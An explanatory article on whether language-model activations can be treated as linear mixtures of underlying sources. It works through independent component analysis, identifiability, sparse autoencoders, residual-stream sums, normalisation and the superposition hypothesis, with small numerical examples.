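# Are neural network activations mixtures of underlying sources?

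## What does source separation assume about its data?

Source separation is a branch of statistics and signal processing that recovers hidden signals from measurements in which they overlap. The standard example is a room where several people talk at once and several microphones record them. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, hoping to split them into parts that each represent something recognisable, such as the language of a text. The voices in the room exist before the microphones mix them. Nobody put comparable sources into the network, so it is far from obvious that its activations have sources in the same sense.

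A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Each layer of the model computes a new list of numbers for every token, using that token's previous list and those of other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and ten thousand documents produced about 7 million points. A single entry often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so entries are hard to interpret one at a time. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space that are easier to interpret.

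### Two speakers and two microphones

The tutorial by Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), *Independent Component Analysis*, starts with two speakers and two microphones. Leaving out echoes and delays, each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on how far away each speaker stands:

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2.$$

In matrix form this is $x = As$, the linear mixing model. The hidden values $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sources. Each column of $A$ is the direction of one source, a fixed vector that is multiplied by the source's value and added to the recording. The equation is a generative model, which means it describes how data could arise from hidden variables. In a neural network, $x$ would be an activation vector, and the value of a source would be its coefficient, the amount of that source present at that token.

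Take the matrix that Hyvärinen and Oja use as their illustration,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first voice reaches both microphones with weight 2. The second voice reaches the first microphone with weight 3 and the second microphone with weight 1. When the voices have the values 1 and −1, the microphones record −1 and 1. Anyone who knows $A$ can recover the voices by solving the two equations, which gives $s_1 = -\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac34 x_2$ and $s_2 = \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$. Substituting the recorded values gives 1 and −1.

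Because $A$ is unknown, one instant of recording supplies two equations for six unknowns. Every further instant adds two equations and two more unknowns, so there are always four more unknowns than equations. The problem is therefore ill-posed until one assumes something about the sources, as Bozkurt, Gorguner and colleagues (2026) note in *Normative Networks for Source Separation via Local Plasticity and Dendritic Computation*.

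Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that knowing the value of one gives no information about the value of another. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the resulting components as independent as possible.

Suppose each voice is uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, which gives it a variance of 1. A plot of one voice against the other fills a square. A plot of the two recordings fills a slanted parallelogram whose edges are parallel to the columns of $A$. The recordings are dependent, because when the first microphone reaches its maximum of about 8.7, both voices must be at their maximum, so the second microphone must read about 5.2.

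ICA gets from the parallelogram back to the square in stages. It first centres the data by subtracting the mean, which is already zero here. Then it whitens them, which means stretching and squeezing the cloud until the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The recordings have variances 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7, and one standard way of whitening them gives

$$z_1 = 0.20\,s_1 + 0.98\,s_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.98\,s_1 - 0.20\,s_2.$$

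The cloud is a square again, but it sits about 11 degrees askew. One unknown angle is all that remains of the problem.

Whitening cannot determine that angle, because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013), a review of later work, gives the example of data that fall with equal probability on the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but when the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the coordinates independent, like two coin flips.

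To find the right rotation, ICA uses the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. A blend of two voices is therefore usually more Gaussian than either voice alone, so ICA looks for the direction in which the data are least Gaussian. A classical measure is kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is $E[y^4] - 3$. It is zero for a Gaussian and −1.2 for an evenly spread voice. For a blend at angle $\theta$, $y = \cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2$, the kurtosis is $-1.2(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$. This is −0.6 for an equal blend, −1.11 along the whitened axes, which are 11 degrees off, and −1.2 only at the voices themselves. Rotating until kurtosis is as far from zero as possible therefore recovers the voices. Practical algorithms often use other measures, since a few outliers can distort kurtosis,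 but the idea is the same in any number of dimensions.

### When the answer is unique

If both voices are Gaussian, the density of the whitened cloud depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the squared distance from the centre, so every rotation of the cloud looks the same. Kurtosis is zero at every angle, and recording more data does not help. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, and here the covariances provide only three numbers (13, 7 and 5), too few to determine the four entries of $A$. The voices can still be separated if only one is Gaussian. If it is the second, the kurtosis at angle $\theta$ is $-1.2\cos^4\theta$, which still identifies the first voice, and the second lies at right angles to it.

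Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its hidden parts can never produce the same distribution of data. Comon's theorem, as restated in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024), gives the condition under which ICA is identifiable. If the sources are independent, none of them is constant, and $A$ is square and invertible, then the data determine $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. These two harmless ambiguities remain because renumbering the voices, or doubling a voice's loudness and halving its weights, leaves the recordings unchanged.

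The theorem shows that if independent sources produced the data through some matrix, that matrix is essentially unique. It does not provide a way to test whether the data were produced this way. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) stress in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any procedure for fitting it.

Correlations over time can also determine the rotation, without relying on non-Gaussianity. If each signal has a different pattern of correlation with its own past, even Gaussian sources can be separated. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (Ogawa and Matsumoto, 2026) treats non-Gaussianity and correlation over time as alternative ways to remove the same remaining ambiguity. Basic ICA ignores the order of the samples, so it can use only the shape of their distribution.

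Linearity matters even more than the shape of the distributions. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proves that the more general model $x = f(s)$, with independent sources and any smooth, invertible function $f$, always has infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order and scale.

The construction behind the result goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952, and it is short. Take any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$. Replace $x_2$ by its rank among the values that $x_2$ takes when $x_1$ has its present value:

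$$z = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1),$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the values observed. Whatever $x_1$ may be, this rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $x_1$. Together $x_1$ and $z$ contain everything needed to rebuild the data. By the standard of independence alone, then, the raw recording of microphone 1 is a perfectly good source, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes as absurd. The trick works just as well after any preliminary scrambling of $x_1$ with $x_2$, hence the infinity of solutions. Demanding non-Gaussian sources does not help either, because one can reshape $x_1$ and $z$ separately to have any distributions one likes.

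Extra information, such as structure over time, can make the solution unique again. Without it, assuming only that the sources are independent and mixed in some way is too weak to identify the sources, and we would learn nearly nothing from finding that activations are nonlinear mixtures of independent sources.

### More sources than dimensions

Comon's theorem covers the case where there are as many sources as measurements. Many researchers suspect that a language model represents far more properties than it has dimensions, an idea known as superposition. In that case, $A$ has more columns than rows and no inverse. For example, if a third speaker with direction (1, 3) joins the room, a recording of (2, 2) could be the first voice, whose direction is (2, 2), at level 1, or the second and third voices at level ½ each, since ½(3, 1) + ½(1, 3) = (2, 2). The recording is therefore not enough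 to determine who is speaking, even if $A$ is known exactly.

The directions themselves may still be recoverable. If the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, it is enough that no two directions lie along the same line. Wang and Seigal proved that the data still determine the directions when one of the independent sources is Gaussian, provided the directions are in general position and there are at most $d(d-1)/2$ of them in $d$ dimensions. For vectors of 512 entries, that limit is 130,816. Even with the directions known, finding how much of each source is present in a given vector requires a further rule.

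Sparse coding chooses the explanation that uses the fewest sources, so in the three-speaker room it picks the single voice over the pair. The idea comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained an algorithm to describe photographs of natural scenes with few active elements at a time, to explain the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined the case with more elements than dimensions. Such a set of directions is now usually called a dictionary.

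Sparse coding is close to ICA. Sparse sources are extremely non-Gaussian. For example, a source that is zero 99% of the time and Gaussian otherwise has an excess kurtosis of 297. Hyvärinen and colleagues see only two real differences between ICA and a probabilistic version of sparse coding, which are that sparse coding has more components and includes noise.

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every data vector, which, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$, and a decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat x$:

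$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each coefficient is either zero or positive. The rows of $M$ are the dictionary directions $f_i$. Training adjusts $M$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following loss small over millions of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c\rVert_1.$$

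The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, which keeps the coefficients tied to the vector they describe. The second term, the penalty, is the sum of the coefficients. It stands in for counting them and pushes as many as possible to zero. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Cunningham and colleagues fix every direction at length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. ICA has the same scale ambiguity, but it is harmless there. With directions of length 1, the coefficients sum to 2.83 if one voice explains the recording (2, 2) and to 3.16 if two do, so the penalty favors one voice.

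Among later designs, TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes. All of these designs use a single encoder pass, which is fast but may miss the best sparse description of a vector, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out. A disappointing SAE may therefore reflect a weak encoder rather than a failure of the mixing model.

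### Four assumptions in one equation

"Activations are sparse linear combinations of features" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four, and they can fail separately.

In the model, each source has one fixed direction. A speaker who walks across the room while talking violates this assumption, because her weights at the two microphones change as she moves. No single column of $A$ describes her, so an algorithm limited to fixed columns will use several.

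Source separation also assumes that the sources' contributions add. When a microphone overloads, two loud voices together produce less than the sum of what each would produce alone, so the equation is wrong even if the speakers stand still. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), most SAEs make a strict version of this assumption, in which the relation between concepts and activations is linear and has no random part.

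The coefficients must also obey some statistical rule, because otherwise there are too many unknowns to solve for. ICA, which *ICA Lens* (2026) applies to language models, assumes independence, and an SAE assumes sparsity. Hyvärinen points out that independence has a physical justification when separate, non-interacting things produce the signals. But two people reciting the same prayer in unison are separate speakers whose voices are far from independent, and any method that uses only the recordings will treat them as one source. Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably distinguish two features that always occur together. The methods that Bozkurt and colleagues build on instead confine the sources to a known range, such as non-negative values, and can separate correlated sources if the samples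 spread widely enough over that range.

Finally, source separation assumes that the sources exist. This is obvious for sounds in a room, but for activations it is a supposition. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown vectors, which they call ground-truth network features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise lists linear decomposition into ground-truth features among its assumptions about representations. This assumption is about how the data arose, while fixed directions, addition and sparsity describe its shape, which data can have whatever produced it.

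ICA and SAEs return components, each a direction with its coefficients, for any set of data points, whether or not these assumptions hold. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the mixing model is false, ICA still finds the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. The components are often not independent, because independence imposes an unlimited number of conditions and ICA can adjust only the limited number of entries in a matrix. An SAE's coefficients are sparse because it was trained to make them sparse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) warns that its results partly reflect "the assumptions baked into our tools".

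Hyvärinen complains that scientists often publish independent components without any validation, and recommends repeating the analysis on separate data sets to see which components recur. This can expose components that are artifacts of sampling. Given a finite sample of pure Gaussian noise, ICA will return whichever angle happens to have the most extreme kurtosis, and a fresh sample will give a different angle. But components can also recur when the data has no independent sources. Suppose points are drawn at random from the outline of a square. Kurtosis is −1.65 along the sides and −1.2 along the diagonals, so with enough points ICA will return the directions of the sides on every new sample. These directions are a real property of the outline, but no two independent sources, mixed by any matrix, could have produced the points, because wherever the first coordinate is not at an extreme,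 the second has to be.

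## In what sense is an activation vector already a sum?

Some of the sums inside a language model can be found without statistics, because the model computes them explicitly every time it runs. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks to it. The attention block has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately, using a large set of simple units called neurons.

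At any layer, the stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added:

$$x = e + \sum_k h_k + \sum_j a_j w_j.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $h_k$ is the output of the $k$-th earlier head, and the last sum runs over all the neurons in earlier MLP blocks. Each neuron has an activation $a_j$, a number that changes from token to token, and a vector of output weights $w_j$, which is fixed after training. Some models also add a position vector and constant offsets, which don't affect the argument. The equation is exact apart from rounding, whereas an SAE only approximates the vector.

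The activation of a neuron depends on the stream $x'$ that its block receives:

$$a_j = \varphi(r_j \cdot x' + b_j).$$

The input weights $r_j$ and the offset $b_j$ are fixed too, and $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

### Three terms in numbers

Take a stream with two dimensions, one head and one neuron. The embedding is (2, 1) and the head adds (1, 2), which brings the stream to (3, 3). The neuron takes the second number, subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to zero, so its activation is 2. Its output weights are (1, −1). The final vector is

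$$(2, 1) + (1, 2) + 2\,(1, -1) = (5, 1).$$

Now suppose the head adds nothing. The neuron then receives (2, 1), so its activation drops to 0 and the final vector is (2, 1). Removing the head's term of (1, 2) has changed the total by (3, 0), which points in a different direction. If the three terms were like voices in a room, silencing one would have left the other two unchanged, and the result would have been (4, −1).

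The neuron part of the equation has the same form as $x = As$, with the output weights as the columns of $A$ and the activations as $s$. Anyone with the model's weights can read off $A$, and running the model once gives $s$, so blind separation isn't needed to find either. This is like measuring every distance in a room and giving each speaker a separate recorder.

The match with the mixing model is poor in other respects. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a model with 50 layers, where the blocks in the first half contribute 100 times as many neuron terms as the stream has dimensions. A researcher can record all the neuron activations as the model runs, but the later layers receive only the total, and many different sets of activations would produce the same total.

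The network computes each activation from a stream that already contains the earlier terms, so the terms are not prior, independent causes like the voices in the room. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of an extreme case in neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which suggests that they detect something in the stream and then subtract it. The coefficient of such a neuron closely follows what it subtracts, which strongly violates ICA's assumption of independence.

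The embedding comes closest to a real source. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed direction, and its coefficient is 1 if it is the current token and 0 otherwise. The text that determines these coefficients also exists before the model processes it. But even these coefficients are not independent, since exactly one is 1 at each position.

### Attention heads and the inside of an MLP

A neuron always adds along a single line. The output of an attention head is more flexible:

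$$h = \sum_t p_t\, W_O W_V\, x_t.$$

The sum runs over the current token and those before it, and $x_t$ is the stream at token $t$, after normalisation. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed. The weights $p_t$, which are positive and sum to 1, set how much each token contributes, and the model computes them for each text. McCormick (2025) calls the vectors in this sum messages, and counts about 8 million of them for Llama 3 8B and a text of 8,192 tokens. The messages do not have fixed directions, because each depends on the stream at the token it comes from. The fixed matrices only restrict a head's output to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

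One can still write a head's output as $x = As$ by treating the columns of $W_O$ as the directions, but this choice of directions is arbitrary. Rotating the head's internal vectors with $W_V$ and undoing the rotation with $W_O$ changes the columns but not the output. In the room with two speakers, the shape of the data could determine the angle that whitening left unknown, but here even knowing every weight does not determine the rotation. Rotating neuron values, however, would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately.

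Researchers can also decompose the neuron activations inside an MLP block, before the output weights turn them into an addition to the stream. Unlike the stream, these activations are not a running total. Setting normalisation aside, the input to a neuron's nonlinear function is a sum of contributions from the terms in the stream, but its output is not. Suppose one term contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2, with no offset. The activation is 1, but the terms acting alone would have produced 3 and 0, which add up to 3. For the same reason, Elhage and colleagues could expand a network of attention layers into a sum of separate paths, for given attention weights, but could not carry the expansion through MLP blocks. If neuron activations behave like a mixture, this must be a result of training, because the architecture does not make them one.

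### What normalisation does to the sum

Blocks in a standard transformer receive a normalised copy of the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a fixed scaling and offset. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, which is proportional to the vector's length. Everything except the division is linear or adds a constant. Normalisation changes only the copy, so the stream itself remains an exact sum.

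Dividing a vector by a number leaves it a sum along the same directions, with every coefficient divided by that number. But the number depends on all the terms together, so increasing one coefficient reduces the others. A tape recorder with automatic level control similarly turns everyone down when one person shouts.

In the example, the root mean square of (5, 1) is about 3.61, so RMSNorm turns it into (1.39, 0.28). At that scale, the neuron's term (2, −2) becomes (0.55, −0.55). Without the neuron, the stream would be (3, 3), which normalises to (1, 1). The neuron's effect on the normalised vector is therefore the difference, (0.39, −0.72).

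In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They estimated how much each attention head directly contributes to the score of the correct next token, first with the divisor held fixed and then with the divisor recomputed after removing the head. The two estimates differed by about 49% of the average effect, so treating the terms as separately scaled contributions is a rough approximation in this model.

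They then replaced the divisors with constants, one layer at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. The discrepancy fell to zero, as it must when the divisor no longer varies. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, the prediction loss on a filtered test set was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalisation. GPT-2 can therefore predict text nearly as well without this nonlinearity, although this report cites no comparable test for current models, which are far larger.

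A few neurons do seem to depend on the division. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons with large output weights that raise or lower the scores of all possible next tokens by about the same amount. An equal shift in every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so these neurons would be nearly useless if they only added to the vector. But a large term also increases the divisor, which shrinks the rest of the vector and makes the prediction less confident. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average value worsened the original model's predictions but had no effect in the version without normalisation. These neurons scale the other terms, which $x = As$ cannot represent.

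### How much the exact sum explains

Removing normalisation does not make the rest of the network linear. Baroni and colleagues also swapped stream vectors between pairs of texts and compared the effect on the output with a linear estimate. The estimate was no more accurate for the version of GPT-2 Small without normalisation, so the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, disputes that this description is useful. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ at one layer, the vector at a later layer does not simply change by $v$, because the blocks in between receive a different input and produce different outputs. The note also points out that the same kind of equation describes a network without a residual stream,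 if the latest layer is given a weight of 1 and all earlier layers a weight of 0.

The objection is right about prediction, as the silenced-head example shows, but it overlooks a difference between the two kinds of network. Without a residual stream, an early layer's output survives only if every later layer reproduces it. With a residual stream, the output stays in the total unless a later block cancels it, so a direction that a neuron adds in layer 3 can still be there in layer 30. This architecture makes it easy to store information as added directions, but it does not guarantee that those directions mean anything or that adding more of one has a predictable effect. The note accepts that additive changes to the stream often work, and asks researchers to justify them by their results.

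Some recent models no longer use the plain sum. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that giving every layer's output a weight of 1 makes the stream grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. They instead let each layer take a weighted average of the earlier outputs. The model compares each earlier output with a learned vector and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (*Depth Memory*, 2026). Kimi (2026) uses this design in K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different design that keeps several parallel streams and mixes them with weights that depend on the input.

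In both designs, each weight is a single number that multiplies a whole vector, so each neuron keeps its fixed direction. Its coefficient is now its activation times a weight that also depends on the input. With attention residuals, a larger weight for one layer's output leaves less weight for the others, so the coefficients depend on one another even before normalisation.

### Any vector is a sum

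Most terms in the exact sum are hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, and concludes that a network's architectural parts are not its natural units. Researchers therefore use ICA and SAEs to look for a different sum with the same total, whose terms they can understand.

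Any activation vector, in a trained or untrained network, can also be written as a weighted sum of fixed directions. For example, the vector (5, 1) is 5 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1). Those two directions can rebuild every vector in the plane exactly, and so can any other two that do not lie along one line. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, any 1,000 linearly independent directions will do. The coordinate axes are not special to the model, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the model's behaviour, at least once the fixed scalings of the normalisation layers are merged into those weights.

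Requiring few nonzero coefficients does not by itself fix this. If a dictionary contains every activation vector in the data set as a direction, it reconstructs each vector perfectly with one coefficient, but it is just a copy of the data. Sharkey and colleagues note that SAE dictionaries approach this limit as they become larger and sparser. Limiting only the number of directions also fails, because it allows the coordinate axes, which are few but need many coefficients per vector. A claim has content only if it limits both, for example by requiring that a dictionary much smaller than the data set reconstruct new vectors from a few directions each.

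The answer also depends on what counts as a source. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that some nonlinear codes can be redescribed as linear ones with "more exotic features". In the case of the overloaded microphone, if each voice is either silent or at one fixed loudness, adding a third source, "both are speaking", with a negative contribution makes the sum exact again. With one such source for each combination of voices, the model could fit any recording.

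A restricted claim can be proved wrong. If three speakers stand still and take turns, every pair of simultaneous readings from two microphones lies on one of three lines through the origin. A single noise-free pair anywhere else would show that two people spoke at once, that someone moved, or that there was a fourth speaker.

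## What do the linear representation and superposition hypotheses claim?

Most researchers who decompose activations rely on two hypotheses to restrict the sum. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents features, which are properties of its input such as being written in French, as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that these features outnumber the dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Together they describe an activation vector $h$ as

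$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$, a column of $W$, is its direction. This is the linear mixing model in other letters, with features as the sources.

Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect the features to be nonlinear functions of the text. For example, adding up word vectors is unlikely to reveal whether a sentence is ironic, but once a network has computed this, it can record the result by adding a fixed "irony" vector.

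### A toy network with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so for *Toy Models of Superposition* Elhage and colleagues made some up. Each feature is a number that is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A small network squeezes a list of $n$ features into $d$ numbers and then tries to rebuild the list:

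$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, which can be weighted towards some features. After training, $w_i$ has a length close to 1 if the network represents feature $i$ and close to 0 if it doesn't. The network's hidden layer is smaller than its input, the reverse of an SAE.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number of features it represents depends on how sparse they are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

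The reason lies in how the network reads a feature back. Before the offset and the ReLU, the reading for feature $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j.$$

The last term is interference, a false reading caused by other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. If only one feature is active, its reading has no interference, and the false readings belong to features that should be zero. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a slightly negative offset removes small positive ones, so serious errors occur only when at least two features are active. If five features are each active independently 5% of the time, exactly one is active on about 20% of inputs, and two or more are active on about 2%.

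Without the ReLU, the harm from false readings outweighs the benefit of keeping extra features. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear version of the network never does better by keeping more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

This result depends on what the loss penalises. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU, compressed 100 features into two dimensions, and scored the network on only one target feature per example, ignoring false readings for the others. When they switched on one feature at a time, the correct feature had the highest reading for 31 of the 100 in one run. With sparser training data, they could fairly easily get more than 50. Readers of the post objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, and Roe and Goldstein concede that picking out a single term of the loss may act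 as a hidden nonlinearity.

A network can also use superposition and still drop features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the original kind of toy network on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. Narrow networks gave some features directions of substantial length and the rest almost none. The number of features kept was always larger than the width, and it rose with the width until the network kept all of them. The width needed to keep all $n$ features, with $k$ active on average, grows roughly as $k\log(n/k)$, which is about 265 here, before a constant factor. When some features are more frequent than others, the network is more likely to keep the frequent ones. So even if language models use superposition, many properties of the text may have no direction.

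The sources in these experiments exist in the same sense as the voices in the room, because a random number generator produced them before the network mixed them. The experiments show that a network can learn an overlapping code for sparse sources when it receives those sources as input. A language model receives tokens and has to compute any features itself, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

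### Two features in one dimension

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a small example. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network must store both in a single number, $h$. It gives them opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

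This works when neither feature or only one of them is active. When both are, they cancel, and the decoder reports that neither is there. That happens with probability $p^2$, while the variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so the share of the variance that the decoder explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For features that are active 5% of the time this is about 95%, and for 1% it is 99%.

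A linear decoder's best estimate of the first feature is $p + h/2$. When the features are rare, this gives roughly ½ instead of 1 when only the first is active, and roughly −½ instead of 0 when only the second is active. The estimate explains exactly 50% of the first feature's variance at every value of $p$, so making the features rarer does not help. A researcher who tried to read these features with a linear formula might conclude that the network had barely stored them, even though a ReLU could recover them almost perfectly.

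Overlap reduces the error only if the features are rare enough. The alternative is to store the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second, which gives a squared error of $p(1-p)$. The overlapping code has a total squared error of $2p^2$, which is smaller if $p$ is below ⅓.

### Three features in a plane

Three directions of length 1 in a plane can be set at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with value $t$, the three readings are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the last two to zero, so recovery is exact.

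If all three features are active with the same value, their vectors add up to zero, just as if none were active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. More generally, raising all three values by the same amount never changes the activation vector.

With two active features, the choice of decoder matters. If the values are (1, 1, 0), the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU returns (½, ½, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. A sparse-coding search would recover the values exactly. The non-negative values that produce this vector are (1 + c, 1 + c, c) for any c ≥ 0, and the search would choose the set with the smallest total, which is (1, 1, 0).

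For this reason, the survey includes recovery in its definition of superposition. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every feature within a stated tolerance. Two rarely active features that share one dimension meet this definition with a ReLU decoder but not with a linear one. Neurons that respond to several features are not enough to establish superposition. If two features lie along the axes of a plane, rotating them by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and do not interfere.

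### Storing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a feature's value, as in $h = Wf$. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation vector is close to the feature's value. The two features in one dimension are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

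A linear probe can also succeed when the mixing model is false. Suppose a network stores a number $f$ as the vector $(f, f^2)$. The probe (1, 0) recovers $f$ exactly. But raising $f$ from 1 to 2 adds (1, 3), and raising it from 2 to 3 adds (1, 5), so the feature does not have the fixed direction that the mixing model requires.

Garg and colleagues then ask how many dimensions a layer needs for $n$ features if at most $k$ are active at once. Classical results on sparse recovery give a width of order $k\log(n/k)$ with a nonlinear decoder. With linear probes, a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough, and they prove that at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary. With 20 active features out of a million, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 220 and $k^2\log n$ about 5,500. The formulas leave out constant factors, so their growth rates matter more than these values. Doubling the number of active features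 nearly doubles the width that a nonlinear decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width in both cases.

The square comes from interference. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so each active feature causes a false reading of about that size in another feature's probe. If $k$ features are active and their false readings all have the same sign, they total about $k/\sqrt d$, which is small only if $d$ is much larger than $k^2$. Adding an offset and a ReLU after each probe does not lower the bound.

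Garg and colleagues require every combination of $k$ features to be readable, including the worst one, while the toy network of Guo and colleagues only has to do well on average. This helps explain why the toy network keeps all its features from a width of about $k\log(n/k)$, even though it also decodes with an offset and a ReLU. On a typical input the false readings have mixed signs and partly cancel, so they grow like $\sqrt{k/d}$. The critical width is also only where keeping every feature becomes worthwhile, and the errors there need not be negligible.

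The split also gives each feature two vectors, one for writing it and one for reading it. In the room with two speakers, the first voice reached the microphones with weights (2, 2), but the formula that recovered it used the weights (−¼, ¾). A probe vector must cancel out the other features, so it depends on their directions as well. Garg and colleagues construct extreme cases in which a feature's two vectors are almost perpendicular, while the directions of different features almost coincide. This cannot happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, because each feature's two vectors then point in nearly the same direction. Anyone who treats a probe vector as the direction of a source is relying on a condition of this kind.

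### Some features or all of them

The claim that networks represent features as directions can be weak or strong, depending on how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) defines the weak form as covering "some or many" of the features a network uses and the strong form as covering "all (or the vast majority of)" them. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many features that are directions does not show that the rest of the network works the same way.

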